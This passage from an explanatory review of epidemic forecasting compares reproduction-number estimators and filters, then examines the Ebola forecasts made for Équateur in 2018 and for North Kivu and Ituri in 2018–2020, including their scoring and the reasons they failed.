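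Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026), in *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, measured this problem for six methods of estimating R. They simulated hospital admissions for influenza, stopped the data at the end of each of 18 weeks and compared the estimates for the last seven days with the true R. In the more irregular of their two simulated seasons, the results were:

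| Method | Average error in R | Calibration error, percentage points | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvRt | 0.041 | 9 | 2.4 seconds |
| EpiNow2 | 0.043 | 17 | 21 minutes |
| EpiLPS | 0.065 | 58 | 0.1 seconds |
| rtestim | 0.067 | 25 | 0.4 seconds |
| EpiEstim | 0.072 | 52 | 0.01 seconds |
| estimateR | 0.072 | 57 | 1.4 seconds |

The calibration error is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of intervals at six levels from 50% to 95%. Those levels average 74%, so an error of 58 points means the intervals contained the true R about 16% of the time. EpiEstim, EpiLPS and rtestim treat the date of a report as the date of infection, so their estimates lag behind the true R. ConvRt and EpiNow2 first estimate when the infections happened. With the whole season's data, both had an average error of about 0.008, which is about a fifth of their average error for the latest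 week.

The test suited ConvRt, Goldwasser and colleagues' own method, in some ways. ConvRt was given the correct distribution of delays, and no late reports revised the latest counts. It did worst where R jumped suddenly, because it assumes that R changes smoothly.

A test's outcome can depend on such assumptions. *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number* found that the default settings of EpiEstim and of a similar program, EpiFilter, smoothed R too much in simulated epidemics. The only exception was EpiFilter in an epidemic in which R drifted at exactly the rate that EpiFilter assumes by default.

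### Filters on simulated and real influenza

Yang and colleagues tested three particle filters (a basic one, iterated filtering and particle MCMC) and three ensemble filters, first on a simulated influenza outbreak and then on real data. The simulated outbreak came from the same model that the filters used, with constant parameters and simple random noise. All six filters produced estimates of the number of infected people that had a correlation above 0.99 with the truth, and by the peak their estimates of R0 and the infectious period were close to the true values.

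The differences appeared only with estimates of influenza from 115 US cities over seven seasons. The ensemble filters had average fitting errors between 113 and 126 estimated infections per 100,000 patient visits, compared with 155 for the basic particle filter and about 250 for iterated filtering and particle MCMC. Some cities had two waves in one season, caused by different strains. Iterated filtering and particle MCMC fit one set of parameters to the whole season, and they sometimes produced a single peak between the two real ones. The other four methods could change their parameters during the season. The simulated outbreak did not reveal this weakness because it had only one wave and constant parameters.

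No type of filter gave the best forecasts throughout. When the filters predicted a peak one to four weeks ahead, the particle filters were right to within a week 57% of the time, compared with 49% for the ensemble filters. When the filters placed the peak two to six weeks in the past, the ensemble filters were right more often, 69% of the time compared with 60% for the particle filters.

Safarishahrbijari and colleagues compared settings of one particle filter using real data, the daily confirmed cases of pandemic influenza in the Canadian province of Manitoba from October 2009 to January 2010. They ran the filter up to day 35, 42, 49 or 56 and forecast the rest of the 91 days. Because the true number of infections is unknown, the test measures only how well each setting predicted later reports in one outbreak.

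Daily reports gave far better forecasts than weekly totals. In forecasts from day 35 with a slowly drifting contact rate and a noisy observation model, the mean squared error was 354 with daily reports, 12,109 with three-day totals and 68,381 with weekly totals, which correspond to typical errors of about 19, 110 and 261 cases. But the error of a model with no filter, which does not use the reports, also rose almost sixfold between the daily and weekly versions. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the error was calculated. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since the filter's squared error rose by a factor of 193.

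They also varied the standard deviation of the drift in the contact rate. On average, values from 0.125 to 2 gave similar errors, while 4 and 8 gave clearly larger ones. In the earliest forecasts, however, errors differed greatly even between 0.125 and 2. With daily reports up to day 35 and a negative binomial size of 2, raising the standard deviation from 0.125 to 2 increased the squared error from 354 to 3,327.

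The assumed noise mattered mainly when the drift was fast. At a drift of 2, raising the size from 2 to 32, which gives the reports more weight, reduced the error from 3,327 to 904. At a drift of 0.125, the same change increased the error from 354 to 455. A fast drift spreads the particles widely between reports, and a stricter observation model probably helps by removing more of the stray ones. A forecaster should therefore choose the two settings together.

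### Changes that nobody simulated

*A multi-method study evaluating the inference of compartmental model parameters* points out that modellers often create test data with a model of the same structure as the one they are testing. Adding random noise to the counts does not change the shared structure. The RAPIDD organisers avoided this problem by simulating individual people, but they used only one random outbreak for each of the four scenarios, so a team could do well or badly partly by luck.

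Reporting is usually more regular in these tests than in real epidemics. King and colleagues fixed the chance that a case was reported at 20%, and Goldwasser and colleagues fixed the share of influenza infections that led to a hospital admission at 1.5%. Incomplete counts bias an estimate of R when the share counted changes, but not when it is constant, because a constant share lowers each week's count by the same factor. For example, if the share doubles over four weeks while R is 1 and the serial interval is 15 days, a method that assumes a constant share would estimate an R of about 2^(15/28), or 1.45.

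Comparisons on real data can make the same assumption. *Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers* compared six methods on COVID-19 cases in Manhattan from December 2021 to July 2022, and assumed throughout that the reports included 28.37% of infections. If that share changed during the Omicron wave, all six methods could be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

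Behaviour is even harder to include. In the RAPIDD outbreaks, people became more careful as the epidemic grew, which tended to lower R. Funk and colleagues' forecasts were too high partly because they didn't assume such a decline. But a model that always assumed one would do well in three of the four scenarios and could fail badly in a real outbreak where people begin to avoid treatment centres. Modellers can simulate that too, as well as sudden changes in reporting like the DRC's reclassification of suspected cases in late May 2026, but only if they think of these changes beforehand.

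## The forecast of the 2018 Ebola outbreak in Équateur

On 8 May 2018 the DRC declared an Ebola outbreak in Équateur, a province in its north-west. The outbreak had begun about five weeks earlier, and it soon reached Mbandaka, a city of about 1.2 million people on the Congo River. By 27 May there were 48 confirmed or probable cases and six suspected. Kelly and colleagues used the counts up to that day to project the outbreak's final size. It ended in July with 54 cases, 38 confirmed and 16 probable, according to CDC (2018), so the projections can be checked against the final count.

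### Estimating the decline of R from past outbreaks

The one-step filter needs plausible values for the starting R and for τ, the rate at which R declines. Kelly and colleagues took both from 13 past Ebola outbreaks. They left out each country's first outbreak because authorities and communities respond differently after they have experienced one.

Records of old outbreaks often show when people fell ill but not who infected them. The Wallinga–Teunis method estimates this from the serial interval. If w(t) is the probability of an interval of t days, and patients i and j fell ill on days tᵢ and tⱼ, the probability that j infected i is

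pᵢⱼ = w(tᵢ − tⱼ) / Σₖ w(tᵢ − tₖ)

The sum runs over all the patients who could have infected i. Adding up j's share of every later case gives j's estimated reproduction number:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ

Kelly and colleagues chose a gamma distribution for w, with a mean of 14.5 days and a standard deviation of 5 days. Suppose three patients fell ill on days 0, 10 and 22. The second must have caught the virus from the first. The third caught it either from the first, after 22 days, or from the second, after 12. An interval of 12 days is about 3.7 times as probable as one of 22, so the method assigns 79% of the third case to the second patient and 21% to the first. The estimates of R are therefore 1.21 for the first patient, 0.79 for the second and 0 for the third.

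Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, consider the method suitable for retrospective analysis but not for an outbreak in progress. The people whom the latest patients will infect are not yet in the data, so the latest estimates are too low. Kelly and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the method only to outbreaks that had ended. They then fitted a quenching curve, R = R₀e^(−τd), to each outbreak's estimates to obtain its R₀ and τ.

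Finished outbreaks have a different drawback, which is that the estimated R can fall even when the underlying R doesn't. The three estimates in the example add up to 2, one less than the number of patients, because everyone except the first patient was infected by exactly one other patient. The average R in any finished outbreak is therefore just below 1, and if early patients have an R above 1, later ones must have an R below 1. In outbreak A, the four-case outbreak generated with a die, the first patient has an R of 3 and the other three have 0, although the rule gave an R of 1.5 throughout. Some of the decline in the fitted curves may likewise come from the outbreaks having ended, whatever the cause.

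### Simulating the outbreak and the vaccine

Each simulation began with one case on 4 April. Kelly and colleagues paired each past outbreak's R₀ with the same outbreak's τ, and combined every pair with every value of the dispersion parameter k.

The filter compared cumulative counts on 11, 13, 16, 23 and 27 May and allowed a difference of up to three cases either way on each date. About one run in 5,800 passed.

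The serial interval had the same gamma distribution as before. *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities*, a later analysis of this outbreak, used a similar mean (15.3 days) but a larger standard deviation (9.3 days). About 7.5% of its intervals are longer than 30 days, compared with 0.6% in Kelly and colleagues' model. The wider distribution has little effect on early growth, but it means an outbreak can seem to be over for longer before another case appears.

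On 21 May, health workers had started ring vaccination, in which they vaccinated the contacts of each known patient and the contacts of those contacts. In a trial in Guinea, this had prevented an estimated 64.6% of cases in the whole ring, including among people who did not get the vaccine. Ring vaccination cannot protect people around a patient whom nobody has found, so Kelly and colleagues multiplied 64.6% by the share of cases that surveillance finds. A study from Sierra Leone suggested a share between 68% and 96%, which gives 44% and 62%. They call these figures vaccine coverage, but the model uses them as reductions in new cases. A reduction of 62% lowers an R of 1.5 to 0.57. The model applied the reduction from 2 June, ten days after its vaccination date of 23 May, because the vaccine was effective from the tenth day in the trial.

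These are the projected final sizes, with 95% prediction intervals:

| Vaccine coverage | Confirmed and probable cases | Suspected cases included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 213 (65–1,450) | 63 (51–450) |
| 44% | 104 (58–271) | 62 (51–153) |
| 62% | 82 (55–156) | 61 (51–112) |

The final count of 54 is below all three intervals in the middle column, though only by one case at 62% coverage. A vaccine was used in this outbreak, so the error of the projection without one is little evidence of how good the model is. The other two projections were meant to cover the actual response, but their medians were still 50 and 28 cases too high.

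The last confirmed patient fell ill on 2 June, according to WHO's situation reports, *Democratic Republic of Congo* (2018). The modelled vaccine began to work that same day. The real vaccine may have prevented cases after that date, but so may isolation, contact tracing or luck, and a 62% reduction alone would rarely end an outbreak so abruptly. Raising vaccine coverage in the model brought the projection closer to 54 only because it lowered the projection, which is weak evidence about the vaccine.

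### Why suspected cases changed the projection

WHO (2018) published the count for 11 May in a news release, and WHO, WHO and WHO gave the next three in situation reports:

| Date | Confirmed | Probable | Suspected | Confirmed and probable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | 2 | 18 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| 13 May | 2 | 22 | 17 | 24 | 41 |
| 16 May | 14 | 21 | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| 23 May | 31 | 13 | 8 | 44 | 52 |
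| 27 May | 35 | 13 | 6 | 48 | 54 |
| Final | 38 | 16 | 0 | 54 | 54 |

In the two weeks before the forecast, the count of confirmed and probable cases doubled from 24 to 48, while the count that included suspected cases rose by only a third, from 41 to 54. Much of the doubling came from laboratory tests confirming cases the authorities had already listed as suspected, including 12 between 13 and 16 May. These cases look like new infections in a count that leaves out suspected cases.

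The simulation projected more future cases because of that apparent growth. With a serial interval of about two weeks, most of the people who will infect others fell ill in the previous two weeks. A run that matches the confirmed and probable counts has about 24 such patients, and one that matches the full counts has about 13. Runs in which R started high or declined slowly are also more likely to match rapid growth. The slower curve was easier to match, and the filter kept 32,431 runs, or about one in 3,800.

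Including suspected cases solved one problem but created another, because the authorities remove suspected patients who test negative, while the simulations never remove anyone from the count. On 23 May alone, seven earlier suspected cases tested negative. All three intervals contained the final count partly by coincidence, since later additions offset the removals and left the final count equal to the 54 confirmed, probable and suspected cases reported on the day of the forecast. Every kept run had at least 51 cases by that day, three below the reported total, so the filter's tolerance also set the lower end of all three intervals.

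The counts were less certain than a tolerance of ±3 suggests. For 13 May, WHO's *Ebola virus disease* (2018) gave 27 confirmed and probable cases, three more than the situation report. CIDRAP's news report *WHO* gave 49 cases for 21 May, but two days later the count was down to 44 because investigators had removed eight probable cases. Kelly and colleagues did not use the count for 21 May, so the drop did not appear in their filter's data.

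*Outbreak of Ebola virus disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, by Nouvellet and co-authors, also projected more cases than occurred. It estimated an R of 1.03 and projected 78 confirmed cases by 21 June, with an interval from 37 to 281. The confirmed count was already 37 on 30 May and ended at 38, almost at the bottom of the interval.

### A regression on 18 past outbreaks

Kelly and colleagues also made a forecast without simulating transmission. They took 18 past outbreaks with at least ten cases and counted the days in each from when it reached ten. 27 May was day 34 for the Équateur outbreak by this count. They fitted a line relating each past outbreak's size on day 34 to its final size, and used it to predict the final size of an outbreak with 48 cases on that day.

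The West African epidemic, with more than 28,000 cases, was one of the 18 and could have dominated the fit. To reduce its influence, the team replaced each size x with arcsinh(x/2), which is close to the logarithm of x for large outbreaks but is defined at zero. They also used Theil–Sen regression, which sets the slope of the line to the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. Suppose four of five evenly spaced points are on a line with a slope of 1, and the last is ten units above that line. Six of the ten pairs have a slope of 1, so the Theil–Sen slope is 1, whereas ordinary least squares gives 3.

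Theil–Sen regression gave a median of 65 cases, with a 95% interval of 49 to 120 that contains the final count. Ordinary least squares, without the transformation, gave 98 (58–170), an interval entirely above the final count. With data only up to 11 May, least squares gave 50 (29–89), which contains the final count, while Theil–Sen gave 28 (20–53), which falls just below it. The better method for this outbreak therefore depended on the date of the forecast.

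### Are the log scores comparable?

Kelly and colleagues scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to 53 cases. They do not explain why they used 53 instead of 54, but fitfortravel's *Ebola in Equateur Province, Democratic Republic of the Congo (Update 5)* (2018) notes that the health ministry had earlier reported a total of 53. The choice makes little difference. For Gott's rule, which uses only the current count of 48, the probability is 48/53², or 1.7%, and its natural logarithm is −4.07, which matches the published score. For 54 cases it would be −4.11.

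The simulations' scores can't be natural logarithms of the same kind of probability. At 62% coverage without suspected cases, the published score is −2.27, which as a natural logarithm would mean a 10% probability of exactly 53 cases. But the 95% interval starts at 55, so no more than about 2.5% of the runs can have ended below that. The other two projections without suspected cases have the same problem. The likely explanation is that these scores are logarithms to base 10, in which case −2.27 means a probability of 0.54%, and multiplying by 2.303 converts them to natural logarithms. The regression scores make sense as natural logarithms already. This is how the forecasts from 27 May compare on that reading:

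| Forecast | Published score | Natural log | Probability of 53 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with suspected cases, 62% coverage | −1.31 | −3.02 | 4.9% |
| Simulation with suspected cases, 44% | −1.50 | −3.45 | 3.2% |
| Theil–Sen regression | −3.47 | −3.47 | 3.1% |
| Gott's rule | −4.07 | −4.07 | 1.7% |
| Simulation with suspected cases, no vaccine | −1.98 | −4.56 | 1.0% |
| Simulation without suspected cases, 62% | −2.27 | −5.23 | 0.54% |
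| Simulation without suspected cases, 44% | −2.53 | −5.83 | 0.30% |
| Least-squares regression | −6.07 | −6.07 | 0.23% |
| Simulation without suspected cases, no vaccine | −2.92 | −6.72 | 0.12% |

In the published scores, all six simulations beat the regressions and Gott's rule. After the conversion, the top simulation still ranks first, but the three simulations without suspected cases rank below Gott's rule, which uses no information about Ebola.

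Kelly and colleagues also made a mistake in their Gott projection from 11 May. They started from 34 probable and confirmed cases and got a median of 68, but WHO's 34 included 14 suspected cases. Starting from the 20 probable and confirmed cases gives a median of 40. Both medians miss the final count of 54 by 14 cases, the first too high and the second too low.

### How much one outbreak can decide

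The best simulation gave the outcome about 1.6 times the probability that the Theil–Sen regression did. This is weak evidence, since someone who thought the two equally good beforehand should now give the simulation a probability of about 61%. The evidence against the simulation without suspected cases at 44% coverage is stronger, because the best simulation gave the outcome 16 times the probability that this one did. But the simulations differ mainly in which counts they used and how well they assumed the vaccine would work, so the comparison is better evidence about those choices than about branching processes. The six simulations also aren't independent tests, because they share one model and one outcome.

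The projections also changed between versions of the study. Kelly and colleagues say they made them in late May, but according to the paper's title page, the journal received the manuscript on 7 September, more than six weeks after the outbreak ended. An earlier version, which UA Magazine summarised in 2018, projected 91 cases without a vaccine and 78 at 62% coverage, and neither pair of published medians matches those numbers. It is therefore unclear which of the published versions the team would have chosen before it knew how the outbreak turned out.

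A small change in the outbreak would also have changed the result. If one more patient had infected six people in June, and those six had infected no one else, the final count would have been 60, which is inside both of the vaccine projections' intervals that the actual count fell outside.

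## Repeated forecasts of the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in North Kivu and Ituri

On 1 August 2018 the DRC declared another Ebola outbreak, this time in North Kivu, a north-eastern province where armed groups were active. The virus also reached neighbouring Ituri and, in 2019, South Kivu. When the outbreak ended on 25 June 2020, there had been 3,470 cases, 3,317 confirmed and 153 probable (WHO, 2020), more than in any earlier Ebola outbreak except the West African epidemic.

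Worden and colleagues made forecasts from ten successive data sets, the first with 102 cases on 20 August 2018 and the last with 875 on 25 February 2019. Each time, they projected the case count one, two, four and eight weeks ahead and the outbreak's final size. They scored the short-term forecasts as new counts came out. The forecasts from 13 October appeared in a November 2018 preprint, *Real-time projections of epidemic transmission and estimation of vaccination impact* (Worden, Wannier and colleagues, 2018), so nobody could have changed them to fit later counts.

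### What changed from the Équateur model

The team kept the branching process, serial interval and vaccine effects that Kelly and colleagues had used in Équateur, but changed how each run got its R. In Équateur, each run had used the starting R and the quenching rate τ of one past outbreak. Now the team drew the starting R from anywhere in the range of 14 past outbreaks (Équateur was the new one) and then drew τ from

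log τ = a + b × (starting R) + random scatter

They estimated a, b and the size of the scatter from the same 14 outbreaks. In a run, R could therefore follow a path between those of two past outbreaks, but it was unlikely to decline much more slowly than in all of them. The largest of the 14 in the preprint's list had 317 cases. The team had again left out each country's first outbreak, which excluded the West African epidemic and a Ugandan outbreak of more than 400 cases.

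The outbreak's start date also changed when investigators linked seven cases from April and May to it in September. The team added these cases to all data sets from 15 September on. The change affects R, which depends on the outbreak's age in this model. If τ is 0.01 per day, R is about 45% lower for an outbreak that is two months older.

For comparison, the team also used a negative binomial autoregression, which predicts the number of additional cases without simulating transmission. Its inputs are the new cases in the last two weeks, the new cases in the last four weeks, and the ratio between them. The ratio shows whether an outbreak is speeding up. For example, an outbreak is accelerating if 30 of the 40 cases in the last four weeks came in the last two. The team fitted the regression to 19 past outbreaks, including the West African epidemic, without assuming that R declines.

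### How the tolerance grew

At every date after the first, the filter applied these limits:

| Data up to | Reported cases | Most a run could be above a count | Most a run could be below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2018 | 102 | 4 | 4 |
| 27 August | – | 6 | 6 |
| 5 September | – | 6 | 6 |
| 15 September | – | 10 | 10 |
| 7 October | – | 12 | 12 |
| 13 October | 211 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 November | 274 (on 28 October) | 41 | 15 |
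| 20 November | 386 | 55 | 15 |
| 6 January 2019 | 608 (on 31 December) | 75 | 15 |
| 25 February | 875 | 150 | 15 |

The count for 20 November comes from WHO (2018), and the count for the end of December from *HPR volume 13 issue 1* (2019), a British government bulletin. The upper limit rose from 4% of the reported count in August to 8% in mid-October and 17% in February.

Worden and colleagues widened the limits to keep the share of runs that passed roughly constant, but it still fell. According to the preprint, about one run in 20,000 passed on 5 September and one in 124,000 on 15 September, even though the tolerance had just risen from 6 to 10. The earlier start date may explain part of that drop. On 7 October the team needed 48.8 million runs to get 320 that passed.

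A run that passed the filter in August had to follow the reported epidemic closely, but by February a passing run could look quite different. Suppose the filter had used the reported counts for 20 November, 31 December and 25 February, which are 386, 608 and 875. A run with 530, 750 and 900 cases on those dates would pass, because each count differs from the reported one by less than the upper limit of 150. This run has only 150 new cases in the last eight weeks, compared with 267 reported. The model easily produces runs like this, which are far ahead of the reports in November and nearly over by February, because a declining R leads to a fast rise followed by a slowdown. The wide tolerance therefore probably made the forecasts too low as well as less precise.

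It also changed the meaning of the 95% intervals. The August intervals were based on outbreaks within four cases of the reported count, while the February intervals allowed for up to 150 missed cases. Worden and colleagues had no evidence that the reports missed that many, so the next published count shouldn't be expected to fall within the February interval with 95% probability.

Comparing scores over time is difficult for the same reason. If a January forecast scored better than an October one, the outbreak may have been easier to predict, or the wider tolerance may have helped. The team also used the early scores to adjust its models, so the early and later scores evaluate different versions of them.

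### The acceleration of October 2018

The log scores usually fell as the horizon lengthened. In the preprint, the largest drop came between four weeks and two months. Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect forecast.

The worst failures had another cause, the simulation's assumption that R could only decline during an outbreak. New cases in the simulation could speed up by chance or because R was still above 1, but never because transmission had become easier. In early October, new cases began to appear much faster, many of them in the city of Beni, where attacks repeatedly interrupted the response. The simulation's forecasts from just before this change scored especially badly.

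It isn't clear how much of the acceleration was real. WHO attributed it to the problems response teams faced and to better surveillance. Worden and colleagues thought a large change in reporting was unlikely and expected reporting to get worse, if anything, as the virus moved into conflict areas. If WHO was right, some of the forecast error arose because the authorities were finding a larger share of cases.

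The preprint's forecasts used data up to 13 October, when the acceleration had already begun. The later counts below come from WHO (2018) for October, ECDC's *Epidemiological update* (2018) for November and WHO (2018) for December. Some are from a day or two before or after the forecast date.

| Horizon | Simulation | Autoregression | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 214 (200–243) | 227 (214–258) | 238 on 21 October |
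| Two weeks | 226 (205–268) | 240 (215–307) | 274 on 28 October |
| Four weeks | 245 (208–315) | 259 (216–395) | 329 on 10 November |
| Two months | 268 (204–428) | 279 (217–501) | 505 on 11 December |

All eight medians were too low. The autoregression's intervals contained the first three counts and narrowly missed the last. The simulation's intervals contained the first count, may have contained the second, and clearly missed the last two. The second is uncertain because the count of 274 is only six cases above the interval's upper limit and is for the day after the forecast date.

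At one week, the simulation and the autoregression had almost equal interval scores of 43 and 44, where lower is better. At four weeks the simulation scored 667 and the autoregression 179, and at two months they scored 3,304 and 444. The autoregression's medians were only slightly more accurate, so most of its advantage came from wider intervals.

All four of the simulation's lower limits are below the 211 cases already reported, and the two-month limit is lower than the four-week limit, even though the case total in a simulated outbreak cannot fall. The smoothing probably caused this, because it uses wider bell curves when the runs' totals are further apart, and wider curves extend further below the lowest totals.

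Worden and colleagues report that the simulation's performance recovered once the data included the acceleration. The recovery seems to have taken some time, judging by the forecasts from 13 October. The team considered its short-term forecasts for January and February 2019 relatively accurate, but this period was easier to forecast. The count rose by an average of about 33 cases a week from the end of December to 25 February.

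The autoregression performed more consistently than the simulation across all the data sets. The simulation scored higher when it was right, because it concentrated more probability near its median, but its forecasts were "prone to extreme failure when they get it wrong". In October, a responder who needed a safe upper limit for the next month would have been better off with the autoregression, but it lost this advantage in the next forecasts.

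### The short-term forecasts of February 2019

The abstract of the 2019 paper gives the last short-term forecasts for 18 February and 4 March. The first of these dates can't be right, because it is a week before the data end. The main text describes the second forecast as a four-week one, which puts the dates at 11 and 25 March. (18 February and 4 March are two and four weeks after 4 February, so they may come from an earlier draft.) WHO and, two weeks later, WHO again published counts for the day after each corrected date:

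| Forecast date | Simulation | Autoregression | Count one day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 933 (872–1,054) | 889 (876–933) | 927 |
| 25 March | 955 (874–1,105) | 898 (877–983) | 1,029 |

This time the simulation did better. Both of its intervals contained the later count, while the autoregression missed the second one by 46 cases.

The simulation's median for 11 March was only six cases too high, partly by luck. Between 11 and 25 March the median rose by 22 cases, while the reported count rose by 102. If the median rose about as slowly in the first two weeks, it was around 910 on 25 February, about 35 cases above the reported count, and the tolerance allowed runs to start that high. The simulated outbreaks therefore started with too many cases and then added too few, and these errors nearly cancelled out after two weeks.

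By 22 April, eight weeks into the forecast, the case count must have passed the simulation's upper limit. No run can have more cases after eight weeks than at its end, so the upper limit for that date can't have been much above 1,295, the upper limit for the final size. WHO had already reported 1,290 cases by 16 April, and the count reached 1,495 on 30 April, according to *HPR volume 13 issue 15* (2019). There were 127 new cases in the week to 29 April, the most in any week up to then.

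This second acceleration was much like the one in October. WHO attributed the rise partly to insecurity and to mistrust of the response teams. The forecasts were accurate while the outbreak grew steadily, but they failed again when growth sped up.

### Projections of the final size

Worden and colleagues projected the final size with the simulation, with Theil–Sen regression on past outbreaks, and with Gott's rule, which uses only the current count:

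| Method | From 13 October 2018 | From 25 February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 274 (210–632) | 990 (860–1,295) |
| Theil–Sen regression | 277 (216–485) | 953 (882–1,136) |
| Gott's rule | 421 (222–4,219) | 1,749 (921–17,498) |
| Cases already reported | 211 | 875 |
| Actual final size | 3,470 | 3,470 |

The simulation's lower limit is 860 because the filter allows values up to 15 cases below the count. The limits for Gott's rule mark a 90% interval on both dates.

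The error is even larger when only cases after 25 February are counted. There were another 2,595, but the simulation's median forecast implied 115 and the regression's implied 78. Even the simulation's upper limit implied only 420. Worden and colleagues described a total above 1,000 as quite likely under all their models, but the medians of the simulation and the regression were both below 1,000.

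The October projections led to a more serious mistake. The preprint said the models did not project growth into a public health emergency of international concern, even in the worst case, but WHO declared one on 17 July 2019. The declaration depends on more than the number of cases, so projected case counts were a poor basis for ruling it out.

The regression probably failed because it compares outbreaks at the same age, and this one had lasted unusually long. By 25 February, more than six months had passed since the tenth case. Of the 19 past outbreaks, 17 had lasted six months or less in total, so they had already reached their final size by that age. A line fitted to such data predicts little further growth, whatever the latest counts are.

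Gott's rule did much better than the simulation in February. It gave a 25% probability (875/3,470) to a final size of at least 3,470, so the outcome was well within its range. It gave a 68% probability to totals above 1,295, compared with only about 2.5% from the simulation. In October, Gott's rule had given only a 6% probability to a final size of 3,470 or more.

In a note from June 2019, when the outbreak had already passed the final sizes they had projected, Worden and colleagues suggested that broad estimates like Gott's may be valuable because they reflect how little forecasters know. That is a reasonable conclusion about the upper tail, but Gott's rule is little help for planning. Its 95% interval in February was correct but ran from 897 to 35,000 cases, which is too wide to be much use in deciding how many treatment beds to prepare. The rule also did worse than the best simulation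 in Équateur, where the outbreak was almost over. Two outbreaks are too few to show which method is generally better, but they show that a narrow interval based on past outbreaks can be badly wrong when a new one differs from them.

### Why the expected slowdown did not come

Worden and colleagues concluded in the June note that the model had overestimated quenching. Their explanation is that the past outbreaks they used did not represent this one.

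Some of the same team estimated the quenching in this outbreak directly in *Estimating the impact of violent events on transmission in Ebola virus disease* (Wannier, Worden and colleagues, 2019), using the Wallinga–Teunis method on data up to mid-April 2019. They found a starting R of 1.69 and ln τ = −6.32, which means that R declined by about 0.18% a day. At that rate R would take 292 days to fall to 1, compared with 52 days if τ were 1% a day.

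The West African epidemic had the most similar quenching of any past outbreak, with R declining by about 0.10% a day. The team thought its exceptional size might be another reason to leave it out of the simulation, but without it the model had no example of an outbreak that lasted for years.

Slower quenching would have helped, but not enough. Wannier and colleagues' curve has R falling to 1 in the second half of February 2019, just before the count began to rise faster. But their estimates of R went up and down, with three peaks above 1.5 and some values below 0.5, which no steady decline, fast or slow, can reproduce.

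Violence may explain some of the peaks. Wannier and colleagues compared health zones with and without a violent event in the previous three weeks. R was higher after violence by 0.17 to 0.20 when they used the dates patients fell ill, and by 0.28 to 0.44 when they used the dates of reports. The ranges come from different assumptions about how easily the virus spread between zones. The estimates based on when patients fell ill are probably more reliable, since violence can delay reports and so create a false rise later.

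*The Impact of Different Types of Violence on Ebola Virus Transmission* continues this analysis up to 5 August 2019, when there were 2,774 cases. The average estimated R was 1.06, and each violent event nearby in the previous three weeks was associated with an increase of 0.04 in R. The average case had 2.92 such events nearby. If violence caused the increase, it raised the average R by about 0.12. Without it, R would have been about 0.94, and the outbreak would have tended to shrink. However, places with more violence may also have had more transmission for other reasons, such as people moving to escape the fighting.

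Worden and colleagues suggest that a model with separate transmission rates for conflict zones might have made better projections. Such a model could have captured the difference between Beni and quieter places once there was enough data. But to forecast an acceleration, it would also have needed to predict where the virus would spread and where the next attacks would happen. A more modest change would have been to let R rise as well as fall in the simulations. This would have widened the intervals, especially at the upper end, without requiring the forecaster to know when an attack would come.

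### Vaccine coverage estimated from the kept runs

The team also estimated how well vaccination was working from how often runs passed at each level of vaccine coverage. With data up to 25 February, no run with 62% coverage passed, and runs without vaccination passed much more often than those with 44% coverage. Worden and colleagues concluded that coverage was below its target. They suggested that vaccinating whole communities in the worst-hit areas might work better than ring vaccination.

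The filter can't distinguish weak vaccination from slow quenching. Suppose R would be 1.8 without a vaccine and vaccination lowers it by 44%, to 1.0. A model with too much quenching may reduce R to 1.0 without any vaccination. Only runs with no vaccine effect will then match the reports, and the forecaster will conclude that vaccination does nothing, although it is preventing 44% of new cases. Worden and colleagues acknowledge in the June note that their estimates of coverage may be too low for this reason.

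The first data sets also provide little evidence about vaccination coverage. The modelled vaccination began on 14 August and took effect ten days later, so all three kinds of run were modelled identically until 24 August. Any difference between them in the data up to 20 August is due to chance, and the data up to 27 August add only three days on which they could differ. Worden and colleagues found that higher coverage looked more likely before October than after it. The change may reflect the move into the conflict zone, but the earliest estimates do little to support that explanation.

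Other evidence does suggest that vaccination missed many people. Worden and colleagues cite an October WHO report that teams were failing to trace up to 80% of contacts. WHO (2018) reported that only eight of the 27 cases confirmed between 16 and 23 October were known contacts of earlier patients. In April 2019, ECDC (2019) noted a substantial number of cases outside the groups that ring vaccination was meant to reach.

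These figures don't give the coverage directly either. If the vaccine works well, contacts who receive it rarely fall ill, so most of the remaining cases will be people who were never listed as contacts. A low share of known contacts among new cases can therefore result from poor tracing, an effective vaccine or both.

The official vaccination figures have the opposite bias. WHO (2020) reported that 303,905 people received the vaccine during the outbreak, 99% of those identified as eligible, but that percentage excludes contacts whom nobody identified.

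## Forecast accuracy by horizon when many teams are compared

The projections for Équateur and for North Kivu and Ituri came mostly from one group. Longer records for Ebola in West Africa, COVID-19 and influenza give a better idea of how fast accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens. Many of these records come from forecast hubs, public collections in which dozens of teams predict the same numbers for the same dates in the same format.

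### Weekly Ebola forecasts in Sierra Leone

During the West African epidemic, a group in London published weekly forecasts of new Ebola cases. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, scored those for Western Area, which includes Sierra Leone's capital. The model was much like the group's later entry in the RAPIDD challenge, and the published forecasts also kept the transmission rate constant after the latest report. The scores start with 24 August 2014, but the group began forecasting only on 28 November, so more than half of the scored forecasts must have been reconstructed afterwards.

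To test calibration, they looked at where each later count fell within the predicted distribution. If the forecasts are good, these positions spread evenly from the bottom of the distribution to the top. A statistical test gives a low p-value if they don't. Funk and colleagues took 0.1 or more as no evidence of a problem and 0.01 or less as good evidence of one. They tried 16 ways of running the fitted model forward. This is how the best one compared with an autoregression and with a forecast that next week's count will equal this week's:

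| Horizon | Transmission model: p-value | Transmission model: average error (cases) | Autoregression: average error | No change: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | 47 |
| 2 weeks | 0.14 | 65 | 60 | 61 |
| 3 weeks | 0.03 | 93 | 73 | 71 |

At four weeks the p-value was below 0.01, so calibration seemed acceptable for two weeks but not at longer horizons. The test used only about 24 forecasts at each horizon, and this version was chosen afterwards as the best of 16, which makes the result look better than it would have at the time. The version the group published had a p-value of 0.02 at one and two weeks and below 0.01 after that.

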